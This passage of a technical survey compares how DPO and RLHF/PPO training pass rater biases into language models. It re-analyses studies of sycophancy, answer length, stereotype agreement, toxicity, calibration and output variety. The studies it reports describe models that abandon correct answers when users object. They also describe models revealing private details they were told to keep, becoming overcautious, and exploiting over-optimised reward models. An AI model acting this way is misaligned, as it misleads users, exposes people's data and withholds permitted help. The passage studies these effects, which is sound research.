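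The results suggest that DPO may learn a bias more strongly in wording than in substance. If raters reward agreement, DPO could teach a model to use phrases such as "you're right" without making it equally likely to accept a false premise in other words. DPO should learn a preference for confident or familiar phrasing more easily, because that preference concerns the wording itself. RLHF should be better at generalizing a preference for agreement to answers that express it differently. However, the experiments measured how accurately each reward ranked answers and did not test these predictions.

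A reward model may also need fewer ratings than DPO to learn what raters like. Shi and colleagues consider a case in which only k of d features affect the raters' choices. With n ratings, the reward model's error is roughly proportional to k log(d)/n, while DPO's is proportional to d/n. If 50 of 1,000 features matter, the reward model's error is about a third of DPO's, ignoring constant factors. DPO loses the advantage of a simple reward because its policy also has to account for what the reference policy would write next, which can involve all the features.

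The proof covers only two-token answers and assumes a fitting method designed to find the few features that matter, unlike ordinary reward-model training. But in a small test with GPT-2 and between 1,000 and 9,000 ratings, ordinary reward models also did better than DPO's implicit rewards as data became scarcer. A more accurate reward model would also learn the raters' bias more accurately. With little data, we should expect DPO's biases to vary more between datasets than RLHF's, but not to be larger on average.

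### A reference policy that favours the rejected answer

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the equivalence also requires a good reference policy. Let δ be the log-probability a policy gives the chosen answer minus the log-probability it gives the rejected one, and let Δr be the difference between the answers' rewards. The optimal RLHF policy has

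$$\delta^*=\delta_{\mathrm{ref}}+\frac{\Delta r}{\beta}$$

If the reference policy strongly favours the rejected answer, δ* can be negative, so the optimal policy still gives that answer more often than the chosen one. Yang and colleagues claim that DPO and RLHF have equivalent objectives only if δ* is positive for every pair in the data.

The derivation of the DPO loss doesn't need this condition. It uses only the change from δ_ref to δ*, which equals Δr/β whether δ* is positive or negative. Yang and colleagues accept this in an appendix, but argue that the objectives still differ. The DPO loss for a pair always falls as δ rises, so in their view DPO drives δ towards infinity while RLHF stops at δ*.

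That argument includes only the raters who chose the preferred answer. If raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, some choose the other answer, and their choices push the policy the opposite way. As in the earlier 60% example, the average loss is then lowest where the gap in implicit reward equals Δr. There δ = δ*, so DPO and RLHF have the same target even when δ* is negative. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF can also end up favouring the rejected answer and describe this as the best trade-off between reward and the KL penalty, but DPO makes the same trade-off.

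If every rater makes the same choice, DPO drives δ to infinity even when δ* is positive. A reward model fitted to those ratings also has an unlimited reward gap. In their proof, Yang and colleagues use mixed ratings to show that DPO and RLHF agree when the condition holds, and one-sided ratings to show that they differ when it fails. If both cases use the same kind of ratings, the condition makes no difference. The difference they describe between the methods comes from overfitting to one-sided ratings, not from the reference policy's preference.

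In their measurements, the condition failed for 45.5% of preference pairs with Llama 3 8B Instruct at β = 0.1. Δr/β averaged 0.20, while δ_ref had a standard deviation of 46.7. Whether the condition held therefore depended almost entirely on which answer was more probable under the reference policy, and differences in length can strongly affect that. An average Δr/β of 0.20 implies an average reward gap of only 0.02, equivalent to a preference probability of about 50.5%, so the reward scores were probably not on the log-odds scale that the formula requires.

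A poor reference policy can still affect how DPO training proceeds. The weight on each update shrinks as the chosen answer gains on the rejected one. If the chosen answer starts 40 units behind in log-probability and β is 0.1, the weight falls from 0.5 to about 0.02 by the time the two are equally probable. With only one rating per pair, DPO would eventually push the chosen answer past the rejected one, but a developer may stop training before then. With mixed ratings, the opposing updates would usually balance much earlier, at the same point that RLHF reaches.

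To test the effect of poor reference policies, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on rejected answers from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then ran preference training on the rest. After DPO, the model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat quality, was between 15% and 17%. With their own method, constrained preference optimisation (CPO), it was between 24% and 28%. They didn't train an RLHF model from the same reference policies, so the test can't show that a poor reference policy affects DPO and RLHF differently.

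CPO adds a term that rewards the policy for making each chosen answer more probable than the rejected one. This may help when the labels are good, but Yang and colleagues acknowledge that enforcing the labels more strongly can also amplify their biases.

The last column of the table gives predictions from theory and from measurements of answer quality, not direct measurements of bias.

| Condition | What breaks when it fails | Method affected | Predicted effect on an inherited bias |
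|---|---|---|---|
| The ratings cover the answers the model can give | Unrated answers can become more common | Both, but DPO has no direct penalty on them | Larger or smaller under either method; greater risk of new evasiveness in DPO |
| The reward model can express the raters' reward | It can confuse agreement with accuracy | RLHF | Larger in RLHF if users in the data are usually right |
| The policy network can express the ideal policy | The most frequently compared pairs have too much influence | Mainly DPO | Larger or smaller in DPO, depending on the pairs |
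| Each pair has enough ratings | Reward gaps grow without limit | Both, but developers can control it more easily in RLHF | On training prompts, larger in DPO at β = 1 and smaller at β = 0.1 in the 60% example |
| Both kinds of reward generalise in the same way | The implicit reward depends more on exact wording | DPO | Confident and familiar phrasing larger in DPO; agreement in new wording larger in RLHF |
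| The reference policy doesn't strongly favour rejected answers | DPO's updates can become weak before the chosen answer catches up | DPO during training; neither at the shared optimum | No difference at the optimum; otherwise it depends on when training stops |

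## Experiments that train both methods on the same data

In theory, either method could pass on more of the raters' bias, so only experiments can show how large the difference is. An ideal experiment would apply both methods to the same SFT model, using the same human ratings, and measure the bias in the ratings, the SFT model and each trained model. The main studies did only part of this. They date from 2023 and 2024 and used models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, so they are better evidence about the training methods than about current chatbots.

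### Agreement with stereotypes

In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) trained Llama-7B and three Pythia models (1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters) on about 100,000 pairs from hh-rlhf. They first fine-tuned each model on the chosen answers, then applied PPO and DPO separately to each fine-tuned model. For PPO they used a public 6-billion-parameter reward model that was trained on the same pairs and agreed with the raters on 69% of held-out pairs.

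They then showed each model 1,152 disparaging generalisations about 24 demographic groups and asked whether it agreed. The prompt ended with "Between Yes and No, I choose". Before any fine-tuning, the models agreed with less than 40% of the statements. After either PPO or DPO, they agreed with more than 80%. Li and colleagues suggest that the increase reflects sycophancy learned from ratings that rewarded helpfulness.

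That reading goes beyond what the test measured. The user in the prompt presents a statement without claiming to believe it. "Yes" was also always the wrong answer, so a model that had just become more likely to say yes would look the same as one that deferred to users. Another test in the same paper helps distinguish the two. Li and colleagues described 983 immoral actions, such as looking at another student's exam, and asked whether each was morally wrong, so the right answer was always "yes".

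| Question | Correct answer | "Yes" before fine-tuning | "Yes" after PPO | "Yes" after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you agree with this stereotype? | Always no | Under 40% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Is this action morally wrong? | Always yes | 43% | 62% | 60% |

The models said yes more often in both tests, and a general habit of saying yes could partly explain why they seemed to become both more prejudiced and more ethical, but it probably doesn't explain everything. A uniform push towards "yes" should move both sets of answers by a similar amount in log-odds, but agreement with stereotypes rose by at least 1.8 and the ethics answers by only about 0.7. If moral judgement really improved, some of that 0.7 came from the improvement, and even less of it came from the habit of saying yes. The models may have become especially willing to say that they agree with things. The comparison is rough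 because these figures are averages over different models and questions.

Most of the rise in agreement happened during SFT, before the two methods diverged. PPO and DPO both started from a model that already agreed with most of the stereotypes, so their similar results are weak evidence that they learned the same thing from the comparisons. The ratings may still have contributed to the rise, since the SFT data consisted of answers that raters had chosen. But imitating the rejected answers might have had the same effect, and Li and colleagues didn't test that.

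Newer models show a similar pattern. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy on three benchmarks after each training stage in three open model families. The SFT models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training, which raised the score in only four of nine cases. In Tulu 3 8B, DPO made the model more likely to echo a user's opinions (from 85% to 92%) but less likely to abandon a correct answer when a user objected (from 51% to 45%). The study included no PPO models, so it can't show whether RLHF would have done the same.

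Some of the changes Li and colleagues found did come mainly from PPO and DPO. In one test, the researchers gave the models personal details, such as a phone number, with an instruction to keep them private, and then asked for the details. The models revealed them more often after preference training by either method. Li and colleagues think the models learned from the ratings to comply with requests, but they didn't check whether raters had favoured compliance.

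About 5.7% of the chosen answers in the preference pairs were highly toxic, compared with 8.6% of the rejected ones, so the ratings tended to favor less toxic answers. PPO and DPO both reduced toxicity slightly after SFT had raised it, as we would expect if both inherited that preference, but the changes were about the size of the measurement error.

Preference training may change what a model says more easily than the associations behind it. In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) tested which personality traits Llama 3 8B associated with speakers of African American English and of Standard American English. Neither DPO nor RLOO, a simpler reinforcement-learning method than PPO, changed the overall pattern much, although the traits the model linked to explicitly named racial groups were easier to shift. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method,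 because DPO used hh-rlhf while RLOO used another developer's reward model.

### Truthfulness across five datasets

Ivison and colleagues trained Tulu 2 13B, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, once with DPO and once with PPO on each of five datasets. They cut four of the datasets to 60,908 pairs each, while the fifth, Chatbot Arena, had 20,465.

The test of truthfulness was TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The score is the percentage of answers that are both truthful and informative, so a model can't do well by evading the questions. The SFT model scored 56.6%.

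| Dataset | Source of the labels | DPO | PPO | PPO minus DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | Votes by the site's users | 56.2 | 54.2 | −2.0 |
| Chatbot Arena | Volunteers comparing chatbots | 58.5 | 55.8 | −2.7 |
| hh-rlhf | Human raters | 60.0 | 58.0 | −2.0 |
| Nectar | Language models | 68.1 | 60.1 | −8.0 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 69.3 | 71.5 | +2.2 |

We can use these ten scores to estimate how much depends on the data and how much on the method. Write the score for dataset d and method m as

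$$s_{dm}=\mu+a_d+b_m+e_{dm}$$

where μ is the average of all ten scores, a_d is how far the dataset's average lies from μ, b_m is the same for the method, and e_dm is whatever remains. The overall average is 61.17. UltraFeedback's average is 9.23 points higher, and PPO's is 1.25 lower. Adding these up predicts a score of 69.15 for PPO on UltraFeedback. The actual score was 71.5, so the remainder is 2.35. Squaring each part and adding the squares over all ten models divides up the total variation:

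| Source of variation | Sum of squares | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 300.6 | 87.7% |
| Method | 15.6 | 4.6% |
| Remainder | 26.4 | 7.7% |
| Total | 342.6 | 100% |

The choice of dataset therefore mattered far more than the choice of method. Datasets that made the DPO model more truthful also tended to make the PPO model more truthful, with a correlation of 0.85 across the five datasets. This supports the argument that models trained with either method learn much the same thing from the same data.

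But the 88% share depends on which datasets the researchers chose. Nectar and UltraFeedback, the two with labels from language models, produced much higher scores than the rest. If we repeat the calculation for only the three datasets with human votes or ratings, the dataset accounts for 65% of the variation and the method for 34%. The method's share is larger because these datasets differ less from one another, while the gap between the methods is about the same as before. PPO scored 2.0 to 2.7 points below DPO on all three, so it may have a small but real disadvantage in truthfulness when people supply the labels.

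The average gap of 2.5 points across all five datasets could easily be due to chance. The gap on individual datasets ranges from 8 points in DPO's favour to 2.2 in PPO's, and a paired t-test gives a p-value of about 0.2. Nectar and UltraFeedback account for 99% of the remainder. PPO may really suit UltraFeedback and do badly on Nectar, or one or two runs may have turned out unusually well or badly. One run for each combination is too few to tell these explanations apart.

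With 817 questions, a score near 60% has a standard error of about 1.7 points. Ivison and colleagues report two different averages, 62.2 and 61.7, for the same PPO set-up on UltraFeedback. Each average covers six categories of skill, so if the categories vary independently, a typical category would differ by about 1.2 points between the two. Noise of this size could explain a gap of 2 points but is unlikely to explain the 8-point gap on Nectar.

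PPO may also vary more from run to run. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B with three random seeds for each method. The weight changes from different runs had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.998 for DPO, but only 0.87 to 0.93 for PPO. This difference is a reason not to rely on a single PPO run, although models with different weights can still behave alike.

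PPO's advantage on UltraFeedback doesn't look stable. When Ivison and colleagues repeated that comparison with Llama 3 8B, DPO scored 71.4 and PPO 69.6. PPO reached 72.8 with a larger reward model, then fell to 62.4 when they added mathematics and coding prompts to its training. The added prompts had no ratings, so the drop can't reflect a change in raters' preferences. That run also did badly on reasoning, which suggests that training had gone wrong more generally.

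The two methods also differed in how strongly they optimised. DPO made three passes over the data with β at 0.01, while PPO made one pass with β at 0.05. At the optimum, and with rewards on the same scale, DPO's setting would multiply a label tilt by 100 and PPO's by 20. Real training stops well short of that, but these settings could still explain part of the apparent difference between the methods. Ivison and colleagues chose them because they worked well in pilot runs, which is sensible for comparing practical recipes but doesn't isolate the effect of the objective.

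The dataset effect also reflects more than the raters' preferences, because the datasets differ in their prompts, their size and who wrote the answers. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* links the sycophancy of DPO models to the models that wrote the answers. DPO on StackExchange scored 67.4 with 500,000 pairs and 56.2 with 60,908, a gap of 11 points, which is larger than any difference between the methods in the table. When Ivison and colleagues trained DPO on parts of UltraFeedback with prompts from different sources, truthfulness ranged from 55.7 to 62.4, although these parts also differed in size.

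TruthfulQA is only indirectly related to the biases that raters show. Its questions don't include a user's belief, so it doesn't measure sycophancy, and it doesn't check whether a model sounds overconfident. Results also depend heavily on the set-up. Li and colleagues used a multiple-choice version and found that accuracy fell by an average of 25% after training on hh-rlhf, mostly during SFT. Ivison and colleagues scored written answers and found that both methods raised truthfulness slightly with pairs from the same source. They started from an SFT model trained on other data, so it hadn't been through the SFT on hh-rlhf that caused most of the drop in Li and colleagues' study.

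### Safety after training on Chatbot Arena

The largest shared change in the ten models was a loss of safety after training on Chatbot Arena. The safety score fell from 91.8 for the SFT model to 67.3 with DPO and 79.4 with PPO. The score combines a test of how often the model writes toxic text with a test of whether it refuses dangerous requests while still answering harmless ones that look similar.

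The data very probably caused the drop under both methods, because none of the other four datasets lowered the score under either one. A second set of ratings from Chatbot Arena, which Ivison and colleagues used only with DPO, lowered it further, to 58.1. The shared drop is the clearest case in their study of people's ratings leading both methods to the same unwanted behaviour.

Ivison and colleagues infer that Chatbot Arena's volunteers tended to prefer more toxic answers. The volunteers may instead have disliked refusals, as other raters do, which would have trained the models to comply with dangerous requests. The combined score can't distinguish between these explanations. In either case, training on these ratings didn't make the models avoid controversy.

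DPO lost 24.5 points, about twice PPO's loss of 12.4. PPO's average safety advantage of 2.3 points across the five datasets comes entirely from this one. On the other four, DPO was ahead by an average of 0.2 points. DPO may have picked up more of the volunteers' taste because of its objective, or because it ran for longer with a smaller β. Ivison and colleagues could have tested weaker DPO runs to check whether the methods still differed when both had moved equally far from the SFT model.

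### Longer answers

Researchers have measured length bias under both methods more directly than any other bias, partly because they only have to count tokens. Raters often choose the longer answer, sometimes because it contains more information. Length becomes a distortion when training on these preferences leads a model to pad its answers.

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained versions of Llama-7B on three datasets. WebGPT contains human ratings of answers to general questions, Stack uses votes on technical answers, and RLCD pairs answers that a model wrote under instructions to be helpful or unhelpful. The study was mainly about PPO, but it included a small DPO experiment on the same datasets. They also report how often the longer answer won in the preference data, so we can compare the labels with the results.

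| Dataset | Longer answer wins | Label tilt | Average tokens before | After DPO | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.23 | 100 | 164 (+64%) | 230 (+130%) |
| Stack | 59.6% | 0.39 | 203 | 248 (+22%) | 257 (+27%) |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.54 | 59 | 68 (+15%) | 94 (+59%) |

Both methods lengthened the answers on every dataset, and PPO always lengthened them more. The narrow gap on Stack isn't informative, because the researchers capped answers at about 256 tokens and both methods came close to the cap. On the other two datasets, PPO added two to four times as many tokens as DPO. These are single runs, and with different settings DPO might have lengthened its answers more.

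WebGPT's labels had the weakest preference for long answers, but training on them led to the largest proportional increase in length under both methods. One reason may be that the ratings were hard to predict from anything other than length. The reward model agreed with only 61.5% of WebGPT choices, and its scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. When Singhal and colleagues compared answers of similar length, only 2% of PPO's gain in reward on WebGPT remained. Length was apparently easier for the reward model to learn than the qualities that people were judging.

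The model's answers had also started out short, at 100 tokens. DPO lengthened them to 164, just below the WebGPT data's average of 169, and only PPO went well past that average. DPO may therefore have moved the model towards the typical length of its training data without teaching it to prefer padding.

Changing the ratings can reverse the effect without changing the algorithm. Singhal and colleagues removed pairs from Stack until longer and shorter answers won equally often. PPO then produced answers averaging 148 tokens, down from the original 203, and a panel of language models preferred them to the ordinary PPO answers 57% of the time. On RLCD, the same balancing only reduced the average from 94 tokens to 82, because the reward model still scored longer answers higher. When they trained a reward model on harmlessness ratings instead, PPO didn't lengthen the answers. So PPO doesn't inherently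 lengthen answers, but removing an imbalance from the labels doesn't always remove it from the reward model.

DPO can also make a model's answers much longer than those in its training data. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia 2.8B on hh-rlhf, where chosen answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. After DPO, the model's answers were about twice as long as those in the data. Most of the increase came in the first tenth of an epoch, and a smaller β produced longer answers.

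Park and colleagues attribute this to errors on unfamiliar answers. They calculated the DPO model's implicit reward for answers in the dataset and found little or no correlation with length. For answers the model wrote itself, however, length explained 30–46% of the variation in implicit reward. They conclude that DPO's implicit reward goes wrong outside the training data, much as an ordinary reward model does.

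Some of that correlation would appear whatever the model had learned about length. An answer's implicit reward is β times a sum of log-ratios, one for each token. When the trained policy chooses the tokens, the expected log-ratio at each step is a KL divergence, which can't be negative. Longer answers therefore tend to have a higher implicit reward just because they have more tokens. A small β also enlarges a slight preference even at the exact optimum, so overshooting the data doesn't prove an error on unfamiliar answers. A smaller β led to longer answers, which fits both explanations.

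Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, argue that DPO's loss itself favours length. The gap in implicit reward between the two answers is

$$\Delta=\beta\sum_{t=1}^{T_w}\log\rho_t(y_w)-\beta\sum_{t=1}^{T_l}\log\rho_t(y_l)$$

where T_w and T_l are the numbers of tokens in the chosen and rejected answers and ρ_t is the probability ratio for token t. If the chosen answer is much longer, it contributes more terms, so DPO may overestimate how much better it is. A reward model gives each answer a single score, so Lu and colleagues regard this as a problem specific to DPO. Their remedy is to sample the same number of tokens from both answers, which reduced verbosity and improved results by 5% to 12%.

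DPO's derivation correctly uses a sum, since the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. PPO's KL penalty also adds up over tokens, so the two methods still share an optimum. Length could still affect how DPO reaches that optimum. A longer chosen answer gives each update more tokens to reinforce, although the weight on the pair also shrinks faster as Δ grows. The experiment is consistent with DPO's verbosity coming partly from its training process and partly from the labels.

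Developers can reduce the bias under either method by penalising length, as Shapira and colleagues proposed penalising agreement. Park and colleagues derived a DPO version, which adds α(|y_w| − |y_l|) to the gap in implicit reward, where |y| is an answer's length and α sets the strength of the penalty. Penalised models at a low β wrote answers about as long as those from unpenalised models at β = 0.5, and GPT-4 preferred the penalised models' answers considerably more often, with an improvement of close to 20% on hh-rlhf. The penalty thus let the models learn other preferences from the ratings without learning to write such long answers.

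### Variety, caution and calibration in later studies

The more recent comparisons use newer models, but none measures sycophancy in models trained with both methods. Yang, Zehr and colleagues measured sycophancy but did not train any PPO models. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, trained models with both methods but evaluated the quality, safety and variety of their answers.

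Their measurements of variety help show whether models become bland. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on human ratings from TL;DR, sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 texts, and scored how much the summaries differed, with higher scores meaning more variety. Variety in meaning fell from 0.46 after SFT to 0.24 with DPO and 0.21 with PPO. Variety in wording fell from 0.86 to 0.75 with DPO and 0.63 with PPO. Both methods removed about half the variety in meaning, but PPO removed about twice as much variety in wording as DPO did.

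TL;DR was also the dataset in which Zhang and colleagues found the weakest preference for typical text. A large loss of variety after training on it could mean that optimisation enlarged a small bias. But variety could also fall if raters had no preference for typical text, because optimising for any reward concentrates a model on its highest-scoring answers, and good summaries of the same text should resemble one another. Karouzos and colleagues didn't measure whether the remaining summaries were more typical than those that disappeared.

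Li and colleagues had their older models continue toxic prompts and measured how predictable each model's text was to the model itself. Both PPO and DPO made the text more predictable than it had been after SFT. The effect was stronger with DPO in the two smaller models and with PPO in the two larger ones, so neither method consistently narrowed the output more.

The limited evidence on caution suggests that PPO makes models more cautious than DPO does. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* describes a way to adjust the balance between helpful and harmless answers by combining the weight changes from separately trained models. When those models were trained with PPO instead of DPO, the combined models balanced the two goals better but tended to be overcautious. We would expect the opposite if DPO's lack of a penalty on unrated answers were the main cause of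 evasiveness. However, the result comes from combined models, not ordinary PPO and DPO models, and the preference data dealt explicitly with harm.

Which method does better also depends on how well the PPO run goes. Dai and colleagues found that DPO's answers beat PPO's when PPO had severely over-optimised its reward model, while Ivison and colleagues found PPO slightly better on average. A PPO run that exploits its reward model could show biases that a well-controlled run on the same ratings would not.

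*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compared how SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning affect calibration in Qwen3-4B. SFT produced well-calibrated confidence, while DPO and reinforcement learning both made calibration worse. The training data contained no human preference for a confident tone. In the DPO pairs, the chosen answer was the correct label, and the rejected one was a random wrong label or, for some tasks, an empty answer. DPO's loss on such one-sided pairs keeps falling as the model becomes more certain. Both kinds of training can therefore create overconfidence without any rater preferring it, so a model's overconfidence alone is not evidence that its raters rewarded confidence.

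## Biases that did not come from the raters' choices

A model that agrees too readily after preference training may have learned to do so from raters, as in Shapira and colleagues' account of labels biased toward agreement. But when DPO and RLHF use the same preference data, they share the answers as well as the labels, and usually the starting model too. The answers, which reflect their writers' habits, or the starting model could give both methods the same bias even if raters had no preference about it. For example, Li and colleagues' models already agreed with most stereotypes before PPO or DPO began.

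### The starting model

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested whether reward models trained on the same ratings end up with the same values. They had reward models score possible answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They then compared the ranks of words about agency (individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success") with those of words about communion (relationships, such as "love" and "family").

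Ten leading public reward models ranked words differently depending on which language model they were built on. Those built on Meta's Llama ranked agency words higher, and communion words lower, than those built on Google's Gemma. Communion words still ranked highly in both groups, taking an average of 5 of the top ten places in the Gemma group and 3.7 in the Llama group. Agency words took an average of 2.3 places in the Llama group and none in the Gemma group.

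Since these models also differed in their training data, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using identical preference pairs and settings. The gap was widest at the start and narrowed over the first third of training. It then stayed roughly constant and was still there after about 77,000 pairs. They also trained on between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from another dataset. Runs with more data ended with a smaller gap, but overcoming most of it took roughly 100,000 pairs. A reward model built on Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models, favoured communion even more than Gemma's did, and no amount of data they tried closed its gap with the other two.

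The language models' probabilities for these words showed the same split before any reward training. Christian and colleagues also calculated an implicit reward, the log of the ratio of Llama's probability for a word to Gemma's. After they gave more weight to words the models were likely to use, "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama model with a Gemma model. DPO's implicit reward uses the same formula, but here it compares two existing models, neither of which was trained with DPO for the test.

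The formula for the shared optimum shows what either method would do with such a difference. Let π_L and π_G be two reference policies, and let r_L and r_G be the rewards learned from each starting model. For a given prompt, the trained policies differ by

$$\log\frac{\pi_L^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_G^*(y\mid x)}=\log\frac{\pi_L(y\mid x)}{\pi_G(y\mid x)}+\frac{r_L(x,y)-r_G(x,y)}{\beta}+c(x)$$

where c(x) is the same for every answer. If the ratings fully determine the reward, the second term is also the same for every answer, which leaves only the original difference between the two models.

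With limited ratings, a reward model can keep biases from the language model it started from, and RLHF can pass them to the policy. Suppose raters are indifferent between "freedom" and "love", but the reward model scores "freedom" higher by 0.2 because of its starting model. At β = 0.1, a policy that had given the two answers equally often would answer "freedom" 88% of the time after RLHF. DPO could make a similar error, since its policy also has to generalise from limited ratings. But RLHF has two starting models, one for the policy and one for the reward model, and their biases may add up if the models come from the same family or partly cancel if they come from different ones.

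These results should apply to human ratings too, because they depend on the starting models, not on who supplied the labels. Many human datasets, including the Chatbot Arena set that Ivison and colleagues used, contain far fewer than 100,000 pairs. If two models trained on such data express different values, the difference may come from their starting models rather than the raters. But one-word answers about the greatest thing ever are unlike most of what raters compare, and Christian and colleagues didn't measure sycophancy. Ratings that directly compare agreeing with a user to correcting one might override the starting model sooner.

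*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared DPO with PPO. The researchers used each method to train Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 on each of two datasets, UltraFeedback and hh-rlhf, which gave eight models. Each model then chose what a speaker would say in situations such as describing a friend's cake that the speaker thought deserved one star. One option was the tactful "not amazing". From these choices, the researchers estimated how much weight each model gave to informing the friend and to being kind.

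Qwen gave more weight to information than Llama did, regardless of dataset or method. Training on hh-rlhf led to more weight on kindness than training on UltraFeedback, but it didn't make the two starting models converge. DPO and PPO mostly gave similar results.

Every PPO run used the same ready-made reward model, ArmoRM, which weakens the comparison of methods. Its developers built it on Llama 3 and trained it on parts of both datasets. Switching datasets in the PPO runs therefore changed the SFT answers but not the reward. This may be why the dataset had less effect on kindness under PPO. It may also be why all four PPO models reached a similar balance between projecting honesty and projecting kindness, while Qwen and Llama differed more under DPO.

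### The authors of the answers

Language models write most of the answers in preference data, and a model's habits can reveal which answer it wrote. This matters most when one model writes all the chosen answers and another writes all the rejected ones. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) proposes a cheap way to make such data. Developers take one answer from a larger model and one from a smaller model in the same family, and always label the larger model's answer as chosen. In the paper's best dataset, this rule agreed with a GPT-4o judge on 80.5% of pairs, and DPO worked about as well with either set of labels.

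Geng and colleagues also showed that DPO can push a model far beyond the answers it is trained on. Llama 3.2 3B originally wrote 5.9 bold section headings per answer. After they used DPO to train it to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two, it wrote 81. When they reversed the labels, it wrote 1.1. SFT on the three-heading answers reduced the number to 4.4, since the model was imitating answers with fewer headings than its own. With DPO, the model instead learned the direction of the difference between the two answers in each pair.

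The same thing can happen with any habit that distinguishes two authors. Suppose author C writes every chosen answer and author R every rejected one, with probabilities p_C and p_R. Given two answers without their authors' names, the probability that y₁ is the chosen one is

$$\frac{p_C(y_1)\,p_R(y_2)}{p_C(y_1)\,p_R(y_2)+p_C(y_2)\,p_R(y_1)}=\sigma\left(\log\frac{p_C(y_1)}{p_R(y_1)}-\log\frac{p_C(y_2)}{p_R(y_2)}\right)$$

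This is the Bradley–Terry model with log(p_C/p_R) as the reward. The reward that best fits the labels therefore measures how much more typical an answer is of C than of R. It reflects C's accuracy, but also its formatting, length and manner with users. A reward model and a DPO policy would both learn this reward if they fitted the labels perfectly.

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculated how well a single habit predicts the label. If C shows the habit in a share p_c of answers and R in a share p_r, guessing from the habit alone is right with probability

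$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{2}\,|p_c-p_r|$$

If C uses bullet points in 70% of answers and R in 30%, a guess based on bullet points alone is right 70% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two authors doesn't change this. When Curci and colleagues paired Qwen3-32B with Qwen3-0.6B, the chosen answer was longer in 81% of pairs, compared with 55% in the original dataset, where a language model had judged answers from many authors. For one pair of authors, formatting alone perfectly separated chosen from rejected answers to a set of maths problems.

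Using more authors should weaken these cues, because the author with a given habit won't always have written the chosen answer. In a test with no judge, three of the four models trained with DPO had better average benchmark scores when the answers came from nine authors than when they came from single pairs of authors. The improvement fits the theory, but Curci and colleagues didn't measure sycophancy or train with RLHF.

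### Sycophancy from pairs that look neutral

The clearest case of response writers passing on a harmful habit involves OLMo 3, an openly documented model. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) took factual questions that the models had answered correctly and had a user object without naming another answer, for example by asking "Are you sure?" The sycophancy rate was how often the model then switched to a wrong answer, across 1,000 questions and 11 different objections.

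The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 had a rate of 12% after SFT and 32% after DPO. It stayed near that level after the final stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. About half the DPO pairs followed the size rule, with Qwen3-32B writing the chosen answers and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected ones. Most of the others came from a pool of 23 models, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Blank and colleagues then trained the same SFT model in other ways:

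| Training after SFT | Sycophancy rate |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5% |
| DPO on the full dataset | 31.6% |
| DPO on the GPT-judged pairs only | 21.1% |
| DPO on the size-rule pairs only | 38.1% |
| DPO on the size-rule pairs with the labels reversed | 0.6% |
| SFT on the chosen answers | 21.3% |
| Six other methods that contrast chosen and rejected answers | 32.4–44.5% |

(The paper's main text gives 35% for the size-rule pairs, while its detailed results give 38.1%.)

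Reversing the labels left the prompts and answers unchanged, so the large drop shows that the model had learned from which author's answers were labelled as preferred. But the reversal also damaged the model more generally. Its accuracy on MMLU, the knowledge test that supplied the questions, fell from 56% to 39%, partly because long-winded answers exceeded the test's length limit.

SFT on the chosen answers produced less than half the rise that DPO did, so much of DPO's rise came from the contrast with the rejected answers. The six other methods also use that contrast, and all matched or exceeded DPO. Their exact ranking is unreliable because some of these models often failed to give a readable answer. The rise appeared only when the user didn't name another answer. When the user insisted on a specific wrong answer, the model already gave in 97% of the time after SFT, so the rate could hardly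 increase.

The preference data did not obviously favor giving in to users. Only 4% of the pairs were multi-turn conversations, and the user corrected a fact in just 11 pairs. Neither answer was sycophantic in any of those 11. Blank and colleagues also had a language model check every pair for agreement with the user's beliefs. When exactly one answer endorsed a false belief, it was chosen only 10.6% of the time.

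That is a label tilt of −2.1, which strongly favours correction. If the model had learned how to respond to mistaken users from these labels, it should have become less sycophantic. Instead, its log-odds of giving in rose by about 1.2 after DPO on the full dataset, so DPO seems to have created this bias rather than inherited it. The evidence isn't conclusive, because endorsing a false belief is different from abandoning a correct answer under pressure, and the data contained almost no examples of the second.

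The effect was also hard to filter out. Blank and colleagues removed the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible, judging by the model's internal activations, and sycophancy didn't fall. It took about 75,000 randomly selected size-rule pairs to reach the full DPO model's rate of sycophancy, so each pair probably contributed very little.

### Which difference between the authors matters

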